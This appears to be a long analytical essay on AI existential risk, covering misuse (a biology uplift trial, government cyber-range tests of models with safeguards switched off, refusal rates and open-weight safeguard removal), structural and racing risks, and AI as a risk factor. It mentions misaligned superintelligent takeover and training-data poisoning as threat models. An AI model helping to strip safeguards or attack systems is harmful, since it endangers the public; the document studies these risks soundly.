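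### How misuse could become a catastrophe

The argument for catastrophic misuse has four steps:

1. AI reduces the skill that a person needs to do mass harm.
2. Some people want to do it.
3. Defences don't keep up.
4. One successful attack is enough.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to reduce the skill an attacker needs, because once software can do a task that used to take a trained person, anyone with the software can do it many times over. For example, an attacker might no longer have to speak the victim's language to send convincing fraudulent messages. Anderljung and Hazell describe a more alarming case from 2021, in which two researchers showed that a drug-discovery program could list over 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours. The program predicted that some of them would be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

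The objection is that turning a list of molecules into a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and much of that skill is hard to learn from text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teaching beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

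The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding compared with 55.3 per cent, and usually got further through the other tasks before failing. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

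This is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the materials and split the work into separate pieces, which a real attacker could not count on. But the models are now out of date, and someone with real training might gain more from AI than a beginner who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also could not show whether anyone could make a pathogen capable of threatening civilisation, which is much harder than the tasks it set.

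### Who would want to

Some people do want mass harm, but there may not be many of them. The attackers in Brundage and colleagues' scenarios mostly have ordinary goals. The ransomware gang, for example, wants 300 euros from each victim and would gain nothing from a global catastrophe. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent real-world AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission, but these don't show how many people would kill millions if they could.

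The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, after trying and failing to make biological weapons. A group like that has the motive but lacks the skill, which is why AI's help for beginners matters so much to the argument. States have skilled scientists and large budgets, but an enemy can strike back at their territory and populations. AI might weaken this deterrent if it made attacks harder to trace, as Brundage and colleagues expected. They also thought that people might attack more readily when a machine kept them at a distance from their victims.

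### Whether defences keep up

Brundage and colleagues expected governments and large companies to protect themselves first, because they have the most to lose, and concluded that the largest attacks would be the least likely. They worried more about attacks on small firms, poor states and private individuals. Whether well-defended targets are still safe depends partly on how good AI has become at hacking, and the evidence on this changed quickly in 2026.

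The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". It gives a model access to the network and a goal, and leaves it to find a way through. AISI reports its main results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

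| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones: a weakly defended company, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower: includes industrial systems | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
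| December 2026 | Zero Energy: a hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None |

AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. Zero Energy was a more serious test because AISI gave it strong security and did not plant a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

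The test differed from a real attack in several important ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, the question Hong and colleagues asked about biology with much older models.

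OpenAI reached a similar view of the same model through its own tests. Its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, has a "High" level and a "Critical" level for hacking. A model is High if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It is Critical if it can find and exploit such flaws across many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September it decided that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. Among other things, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them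 into a working attack.

"Critical" describes what a model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI then released Astra because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards, although AISI's later results support OpenAI's view of the model's ability.

Defenders can use these models too. AISI staff spent two weeks using several of them to look for faults in a test version of AISI's own research platform, and fixed several real ones. Anderljung and Hazell note that a defender who could remove every flaw from a piece of software would eventually be safe from this kind of attack. The danger is greatest while attackers have the new tools and many organisations still run old systems. Defenders have less reason for hope in biology, because the human body can't be updated like software.

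### Whether one success is enough

Dewey's calculation about risky AI projects also applies to attackers. If 100 groups each had a 1 per cent chance of carrying out a devastating attack, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is too pessimistic because a failed plot alerts the police and shows defenders what to fix.

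The last step has a larger problem. In the story of the lone superintelligence, one failure is enough because the winner prevents anyone from correcting it. A human attacker usually lacks that power. In Brundage and colleagues' ransomware scenario, the program infects hundreds of millions of devices, and then software companies send out a fix. A cyberattack on a national power grid could kill a great many people without being existential in Bostrom's sense, because the world could still rebuild.

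So most misuse, including most of what the cyber tests address, is probably not existential by itself. An engineered pandemic is the clearest exception, because a pathogen replicates and one release could be enough. Insiders who used AI to seize power could also do permanent harm without killing many people, and an attack could lead to something worse, such as a nuclear war. Catastrophic misuse also requires an AI that obeys its user, and some critics deny that anybody could use a superintelligence this way.

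### What refusals can and cannot do

An AI aligned only with its user will help a user who wants to poison someone. An AI can refuse such misuse only if its developer has given it goals that override the user's.

Refusals help most against people with bad intentions and little skill, who worry Hong and colleagues' readers most, because they are the least able to build or modify a model of their own. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI also checks requests automatically and applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

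None of this works on open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model itself, so anyone can run it and remove the safeguards. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On those figures, refusals by the best closed models give defenders less than a year before attackers can get similar help from an open-weight model.

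Other remedies are also needed, and Anderljung and Hazell group them by when they act. Before an attack, companies can check who their customers are, and chemical suppliers can screen custom orders for dangerous substances. During an attack, defenders can limit its spread. Afterwards, the police can find those responsible, which is easier if the developer keeps records. Society usually prefers to punish crimes after the fact, because by then it is clearer who did what. That makes little sense when an attack could kill millions or the attacker expects to die in it.

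Restricting AI itself also blocks good uses. To compare the harm prevented with the benefit lost, Anderljung and Hazell divide the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from legitimate use, then multiply by how much more strongly a restriction affects misuse than legitimate use. Suppose a model does ten times as much good as harm, and a restriction would prevent 60 per cent of the harm but also 3 per cent of the benefit. The result is 0.1 × (60/3) = 2, so the restriction prevents twice as much harm as benefit. A small chance of an enormous harm can therefore justify a fairly crude restriction, although the answer depends on a probability that nobody knows well.

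OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and expected its safeguards to slow down some legitimate work, including work on defence. This is a problem if the main danger is that defenders are too slow. Such controls also don't stop the company or government that runs them from misusing its own AI.

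## Structural risk

By 2019, writers on AI policy usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for example because their designers specified the wrong objective. By that definition, a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence would also count as an accident.

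In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe argued that people who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. They will then propose ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits, but may miss the reasons why somebody was likely to do something similar sooner or later. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to add a "structural perspective" by asking how AI changes the situations in which people act, and how those situations affect what people do with AI. Structural risk is risk that arises in either of these ways.

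### AI's effect on structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to hit back after a surprise attack, known as a second-strike capability. States protect this capability by hiding and hardening their weapons. AI might process sensor data well enough to find missiles and submarines that used to be safe. In a crisis, a government that did not want a war could then escalate first because it feared losing its weapons. Nobody would have misused AI, no AI system would have malfunctioned, and the fighting might not involve AI. If the war were bad enough, AI would have been an existential risk factor, something that raises the probability of existential catastrophe whether or not it causes one directly.

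Zwetsloot and Dafoe said that the plausibility of this scenario remained to be seen. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds that even a suspicion that one side could destroy the other's arsenal might upset the balance. This could happen even if AI were not very good at finding submarines, as long as admirals believed it was.

Hacking creates a similar problem. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, each state has more reason to break into its rivals' networks before a crisis, even if it only wants to protect itself. The rivals can't easily tell a defensive intrusion from an aggressive one. This argument depends on attackers gaining more than defenders, and AISI's 2026 hacking tests did not show whether they do.

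### Structure's effect on AI

In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

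Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change such pressures by making every company follow the same rules, but no comparable authority exists between countries. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. If his counterparts reason the same way, one mistaken report about the other side could start everybody building. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that rivals can sometimes agree to hold back, at least for a while.

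### The counterfactual test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by asking what would have happened if someone had behaved better. From the misuse perspective, the harm might have been avoided if a malicious person had acted differently, and from the accident perspective, if an engineer had been more careful. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if any one person or organisation behaved better. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what started the snow moving.

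Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On a prominent account, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. A calmer war minister would have had the same timetable and the same fear of his neighbours, so on this account the risk would hardly have changed. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, and if one emperor could have stopped the war by refusing to mobilise, it is a weaker example of structural risk.

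In the Uber case, one engineer could presumably have saved the pedestrian by insisting on the brake. But the test is about the level of risk, and a different engineer would have worked under the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that more and better engineers might have helped. The chief executive alone might also have removed much of the pressure, so this looks like a mixed case.

The benefit of a laboratory keeping its safety tests depends on its rivals. If it leads by years, its restraint removes most of the danger, but if five equally hasty laboratories are a few months behind, its restraint mostly changes who causes the disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which a company completes every safety process and still drifts towards failure without negligence or malice. The argument relies on a pattern found in three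 earlier technological disasters, so its strength depends on how closely AI companies resemble the organisations behind them.

### A race in numbers

An invented example shows how laboratories can end up racing even when all of them would prefer that everyone be cautious. Laboratories A and B compete for a prize worth 100. If both are cautious or both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 90 per cent of the time. There is no danger if both are cautious, but if either races, there is a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe that makes the prize worthless. A laboratory's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that no catastrophe happens, times 100. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

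| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 50, 50 | 7, 63 |
| A races | 63, 7 | 35, 35 |

If B is cautious, A gets 63 by racing and 50 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 35 by racing and 7 by being cautious. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 35, although each would get 50 if both were cautious. Neither has made a mistake or wants a catastrophe.

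The race passes the counterfactual test because I assumed that one racing laboratory is as dangerous as two, so the danger stays at 30 per cent if A alone reforms. Suppose instead that each racing laboratory has an independent 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent, and if A alone stops, it falls to 30 per cent. Both laboratories still prefer to race, but either could now do a lot of good by stopping. An incentive to race therefore does not show that individual restraint is useless.

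A regulator can change the payoffs by fining laboratories that race. With a fine of 30, a laboratory gets 33 by racing against a cautious rival and 5 by racing against another racer, so caution is better in both cases. With a fine of 20, it gets 43 and 15, and caution is better only if it trusts the other laboratory to be cautious too.

Real companies may not face these payoffs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing firms, and shows how the pursuit of profit might lead both the provider and its customers to invest in safety. Customers who lose money from accidents will pay for reliability, which helps with frequent and visible failures but much less with a rare disaster that would bankrupt the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind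 those that put speed first, and that companies have too little reason to prevent harm from AI because much of it falls on outsiders.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after every further round.

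Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those with 60 per cent, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Further analysis suggested that players were responding to each other. They were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and this held in every version of the analysis. The evidence that falling behind made players reckless was weaker and statistically significant in only some versions.

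These later findings came from looking through the data after the main predictions had failed, so they need a fresh test. Also, only the player who took the risk faced a penalty in the game, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everybody. Shared risk might make people more careful, because their own recklessness could ruin their opponent too, or less careful, because their opponent could ruin them anyway.

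### The dispute over accidents and misuse

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked people to add a third perspective to accidents and misuse. David Krueger, Critch's co-author on the 2020 paper about existential safety, wanted people to stop dividing existential risk ("x-risk") into categories like these. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argued that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable when the developers should have known better, and that "misuse" brings to mind a supervillain. He thought almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. He expected reckless deployment unless there was regulation, and compared the problem to climate change.

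Several people replied that Krueger was wrong about what the words imply. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the term that excused everyone, because it suggested that no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think that developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them towards less caution.

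Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended the distinction between misuse and accidents for a different reason. Newcomers often assume that anyone who warns about AI killing everybody means that somebody will tell it to. Byrnes needed a short way to say that AI might do this even if the people who switched it on didn't want it to. He agreed, though, that the two categories don't cover everything. If two countries fought a war with AI systems that obeyed their generals, and humanity died in the crossfire, he would call it neither misuse nor an accident.

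I think Krueger is right that the two labels leave out much of what matters, and Byrnes is right that intended and unintended outcomes still need separate names. Krueger's post included a scale of blame, adapted from law, that better describes the cases in between. It runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents that nobody could have expected. A laboratory that knowingly takes a 5 per cent chance of disaster would be reckless on this scale, whatever its competitors were doing.

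Another criticism, made in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), is that structure is primarily a perspective on the causes of a risk, not a separate class of events. The Uber crash had structural causes but was also partly an accident, and competitive publishing might spread a language model that somebody then misuses. Clarke and Whittlestone separated "AI risks with structural causes", like the Uber crash, from "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", like a nuclear war that starts because missiles are no longer safe. They also noted that the avalanche idea is essentially what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues regardless of which agents carry out its steps.

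If any risk can have structural causes, it makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural. Krueger recommended their article as a good primer, but he also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, which is the sort of claim they had warned against. His claim could still make sense under a definition they allowed, in which structural risks are those where structural causes are especially important, provided that the writer states this definition and accepts a vague boundary.

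Sam Clarke, who had also helped to run the 2020 survey of specialists, later wrote in reply to a comment on the article that the category of structural risk now seemed mostly to add confusing abstraction. Clarke argued that things go wrong because of ill intent, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three, so it is unclear when a failure is "mostly" due to incentives. This is a strong objection to sorting catastrophes by cause, but a weaker one to the counterfactual test, because anyone who wants to reduce a risk still has to know whether persuading one laboratory would help or whether all of them have to agree.

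### Attempts to classify and measure it

Other writers still used structure as a category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach and covers four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Dafoe was a co-author, and the paper uses his earlier test to define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

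This definition is stricter than the 2019 version because it excludes harms that one change would have prevented. A different decision by one engineer about a brake might well have prevented the Uber crash, in which case the crash would not count as structural. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and are not a categorisation. They also leave structural risks out of the rest of their plan, because each one tends to need its own solution and many need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone.

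A list that includes competition as a separate risk has to avoid counting the same disaster twice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists "competitive dynamics" as a risk and defines it as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. But if a racing company releases a misaligned system that takes over, the catastrophe also counts as a misalignment risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms and is not a separate initiating event. I find that approach more useful for estimating probabilities, though it may lead readers to underrate a cause that several dangers share.

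Kilian's paper, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, is the most ambitious attempt to organise the subject. Its first two categories, much like Clarke and Whittlestone's, are social pressures that lead to dangerous AI and AI systems that disrupt society. Kilian adds a third for feedback loops. For example, companies hurry to stay ahead of their competitors, governments invest more because they fear rival countries, and the investment speeds up the companies again. Kilian admits that deciding which cause came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", which makes it hard to separate the third category from the first two.

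Kilian also proposes a structural risk index, modelled on the indices that governments and companies use to judge political stability. It would measure how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces build it into their work, how good AI policy is, and how much people and organisations depend on AI. Analysts would put each measure on a common scale, using public statistics where they exist and expert judgement of sources such as press reports where they don't. The results could supply starting conditions for simulations in which companies, states and individuals react to one another. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) also favours using simulations to study how several small effects might compound until a society depends on AI for its decisions.

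Kilian acknowledges that the index would measure forces thought to drive risk, not the probability of any particular harm, and that much of it would rest on subjective judgement. Adding the parts together is also a problem, because a country that uses a lot of AI under good rules could get the same total as one that uses little under bad rules, although the two would need quite different policies. Checking the index would also require a record of past failures, which hardly exists, at least for AI agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can use, describes the agents' structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

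## AI as a factor that raises other existential risks

A list of AI risks might leave out a nuclear war that AI made more likely, because nuclear weapons would cause the deaths. In chapter 6 of *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to count such cases. He distinguishes risks that could themselves destroy humanity's long-term potential from existential risk factors, which make such a catastrophe more likely.

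Ord borrowed the idea of a risk factor from public health. Researchers can sort ill health by disease, but they can also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked, including some heart attacks as well as some cancers.

His measure of a factor F compares two probabilities. Let X be an existential catastrophe and f the level of F. The present level is f_sq (for "status quo"), and f_min is the lowest level that people could achieve. Then:

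contribution of F = Pr(X | f = f_sq) − Pr(X | f = f_min)

The vertical bar means "given that". An existential security factor lowers the probability of catastrophe. Ord thought education, peace and prosperity might be examples.

Ord's leading example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave a world able to recover. But it could also push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones, and it would make them cooperate less on everything else. Ord guessed that removing the prospect of such a war this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk, which he put at about one in six. That would be more than a percentage point and at least as much as all natural risks combined. In the book, he called it "almost unthinkable" that great powers would fight each other within the decade, but he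 later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought the danger closer.

### A worked example

Suppose that, without AI, nuclear war has a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and a pandemic has a 3 per cent chance. These numbers are invented. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.98 × 0.97, or 95.06 per cent, so the total risk is 4.94 per cent.

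If we add AI, it has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe directly, for example through a takeover, and it raises the risk from nuclear war to 3 per cent and from pandemics to 4.5 per cent.

| | AI directly | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Total risk | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 2% | 3% | 4.94% | – |
| Direct effect only | 5% | 2% | 3% | 9.69% | 4.75 |
| Factor effect only | 0% | 3% | 4.5% | 7.37% | 2.43 |
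| Both | 5% | 3% | 4.5% | 12.00% | 7.06 |

The two effects add up to about 7.2 points, slightly more than the 7.1 points that AI adds in total. A world that AI has already destroyed can't also be destroyed by a nuclear war, so adding the effects separately counts some worlds twice.

On these numbers, a solution to misalignment that removed all of the direct risk would still leave about a third of AI's contribution. This is a form of the objection to the premise that whoever solves alignment first solves the main problem. A defender of the premise could reply that an aligned superintelligence would also reduce the other risks, as Yudkowsky expected, so the figures in the middle columns should fall once alignment succeeds.

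The table also assumes that the lowest achievable level of AI is zero, which is hard to believe. If governments could at best slow and regulate AI, the three risks might fall only to 3, 2.5 and 4 per cent, for a combined risk of 9.2 per cent. AI's contribution on Ord's formula would then be 2.8 percentage points instead of 7.1, although the technology and its dangers would be the same.

### States, companies and information

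Ord's main worry about AI was an unaligned system, which he gave about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen applied his idea of a risk factor to AI that already existed or was clearly on its way to being deployed. They drew a diagram with arrows showing how the effects of AI might lead to established existential risks.

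Most of the ways AI could raise other existential risks involve relations between states. Governments that believe they are in an AI race may cooperate less, skimp on safety and spend more on autonomous weapons, even if their rivals' progress in AI is harmless. If the race became military, a nuclear first strike would become more likely, and rivalry might also tempt states to develop biological weapons. The international convention against such weapons is a weak barrier, with an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. A race would also take money and attention away from dealing with other dangers.

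Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat hacking as part of this path because they think it contributes to existential risk mainly by making states more afraid of each other. They acknowledge that experts disagree over whether AI will favour attackers, but are persuaded that it will. One reason is that attackers can corrupt the data an AI defence learns from, which gives them a new method of attack. In a medical example, adding 8 per cent faulty data to the training set of a system that recommended drug doses changed the doses of half the patients by more than 75 per cent.

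A second path is corporate power. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $183 billion, which would rank it 54th among countries by GDP. The comparison exaggerates Alphabet's size, because revenue includes the cost of what a company buys from others and GDP does not. Their better evidence is a 2021 dispute in Australia, when the government wanted technology companies to pay for news. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, before they reached an agreement.

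Companies with that much influence might lobby against rules or divide politicians over how to regulate them, which would leave governments less able to deal with existential risks. This path seems the weakest of the main three because it leads to worse political decisions in general rather than to a particular catastrophe. A government might make worse decisions for decades without failing at the few that matter for survival.

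The third path is through information. Search engines and social media use AI to choose what people see, and companies tune it to hold attention, which often favours angry or misleading posts. AI can also fabricate convincing recordings, which lets politicians dismiss genuine recordings of themselves as fakes, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". People who can't agree on what is happening will find it harder to act together.

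That matters most for dangers that require the public to take part in the response. During COVID-19, false claims about vaccines spread widely on social media, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect the same problem to make a worse pandemic harder to contain. They make a similar argument about climate change. COVID-19 may be a poor guide to an existential pandemic, though. People could doubt the danger of a disease that most patients survived, but they might trust official warnings more if half their neighbours were dying.

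Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also include surveillance, which could help a repressive regime last indefinitely. They judged it less important than relations between states because it affected only one of their six sources of risk, while relations between states affected five. They called this comparison highly uncertain. It also ignores the size of each effect, so surveillance could matter more if its single effect is large enough.

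Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also proposed that malicious use of AI could contribute to engineered pandemics, though they admitted that this link was speculative. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues neither confirmed it nor ruled it out.

### Whether everything becomes a risk factor

Almost anything raises the probability of catastrophe by some amount. For example, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw an arrow from AI to climate risk because training AI uses energy. They cite an estimate that training one language model produced 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That is a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of tonnes the world emits each year, yet by the plain definition both the training run and the flights are existential risk factors.

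Ord's formula measures how much a factor contributes to existential risk, so a factor that contributes a millionth of a percentage point still counts but doesn't need much attention. Most writing about AI as a risk factor doesn't estimate that contribution, so the formula can't support its arguments.

AI may also reduce the other existential risks. Ord recognised that some variables raise existential risk over part of their range and lower it over another. Economic growth, for instance, pays for both vaccines and weapons. AI could easily be a variable of this kind, since it might help researchers make vaccines while making nuclear deterrence less stable. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI could help a great deal against existential risks, but they deliberately leave those benefits out.

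This matters because Ord's contribution is a net figure. In the invented example, if AI raised nuclear risk from 2 to 3 per cent but halved pandemic risk from 3 to 1.5 per cent, the total, leaving aside AI's direct risk, would fall from 4.94 to 4.46 per cent. AI's indirect effect would then make the world safer. A diagram of only harmful paths can show that AI might raise other risks, but not that it does so on balance.

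### Estimates without past cases

Nobody can count past existential catastrophes to see what raises their frequency, so Ord relied on judgement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the estimates should show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". He thought any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

Uncertainty that large can obscure a factor effect. If the 5 per cent direct risk in the example could be anywhere from 1.7 to 15 per cent, that range is far wider than the 2.4 points that AI adds through nuclear war and pandemics. An analyst could then hardly tell whether the indirect effect was most of the risk from AI or a small part of it.

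*A Critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote after seven weeks of work on Ord's chapter, raises two more doubts. They found no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and they pointed out that experts often predict political events worse than simple rules do. They also could not see how to combine Ord's ways of judging a risk. One person might put AI first because it is the most probable and may give no warning, while another puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would make humanity more vulnerable to other risks. Without a rule for weighing these considerations, each can choose the ones that support what they already believed.

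The four disagreed about whether unreliable numbers are better than none. A middle course is to estimate only the links in a causal chain that have happened before. Researchers can measure whether false posts make people less likely to accept a vaccine, or whether faster analysis of sensor data shortens the time officers take to reach a decision. They can't measure the last link, from a very bad pandemic or war to a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Good evidence about the early links would rule out some paths, which would be useful even if nobody could put a number on the rest.

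### Harm that accumulates

Ord's risk factors still lead to a recognisable catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that AI could also end civilisation without a single dominant cause. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, existential risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by superintelligent AI, as in the story of the lone superintelligence. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to withstand shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate.

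Kasirzadeh explains the difference by tracing how a disturbance spreads. A single superintelligence reaches almost every part of the world's economy and infrastructure, and each gain in resources makes the next one easier. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each affect only some parts of society at first. For example, a market crash makes people trust their government less, and a government that few people trust handles the next crash badly.

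She illustrates this with the "perfect storm MISTER", a scenario set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Rival blocs led by the United States and China have split the world economy. Fake recordings have made rational public debate almost impossible, and many people censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching.

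In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, while small errors in AI systems grow into failures in hospitals and communications. Governments can't coordinate because each is dealing with its own crisis, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

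The scenario shows clearly how seemingly separate troubles could make each other worse. It is a less convincing example of the hypothesis, because Kasirzadeh says a modest disturbance could be enough to bring down a weakened society, whereas the attack in the scenario blacks out three continents. A reader can't tell how much of the collapse is due to the attack rather than to fifteen years of accumulated damage.

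Ord, by contrast, defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event and explicitly excludes a combination of events that is bad in sum. In his terms, the lost jobs and lost trust would be risk factors, and the collapse would be the catastrophe. The two accounts are therefore closer than they look, but Kasirzadeh's emphasis on interaction matters when estimating risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mass unemployment alone adds one point of existential risk, distrust of government alone adds one, and both together add five. Calculating each factor's contribution while the other is low would give a total of two points and miss the other three.

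### Whether recoverable harms can add up

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies have collapsed many times and humanity has recovered each time. She replies that past civilisations were far less connected than ours, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

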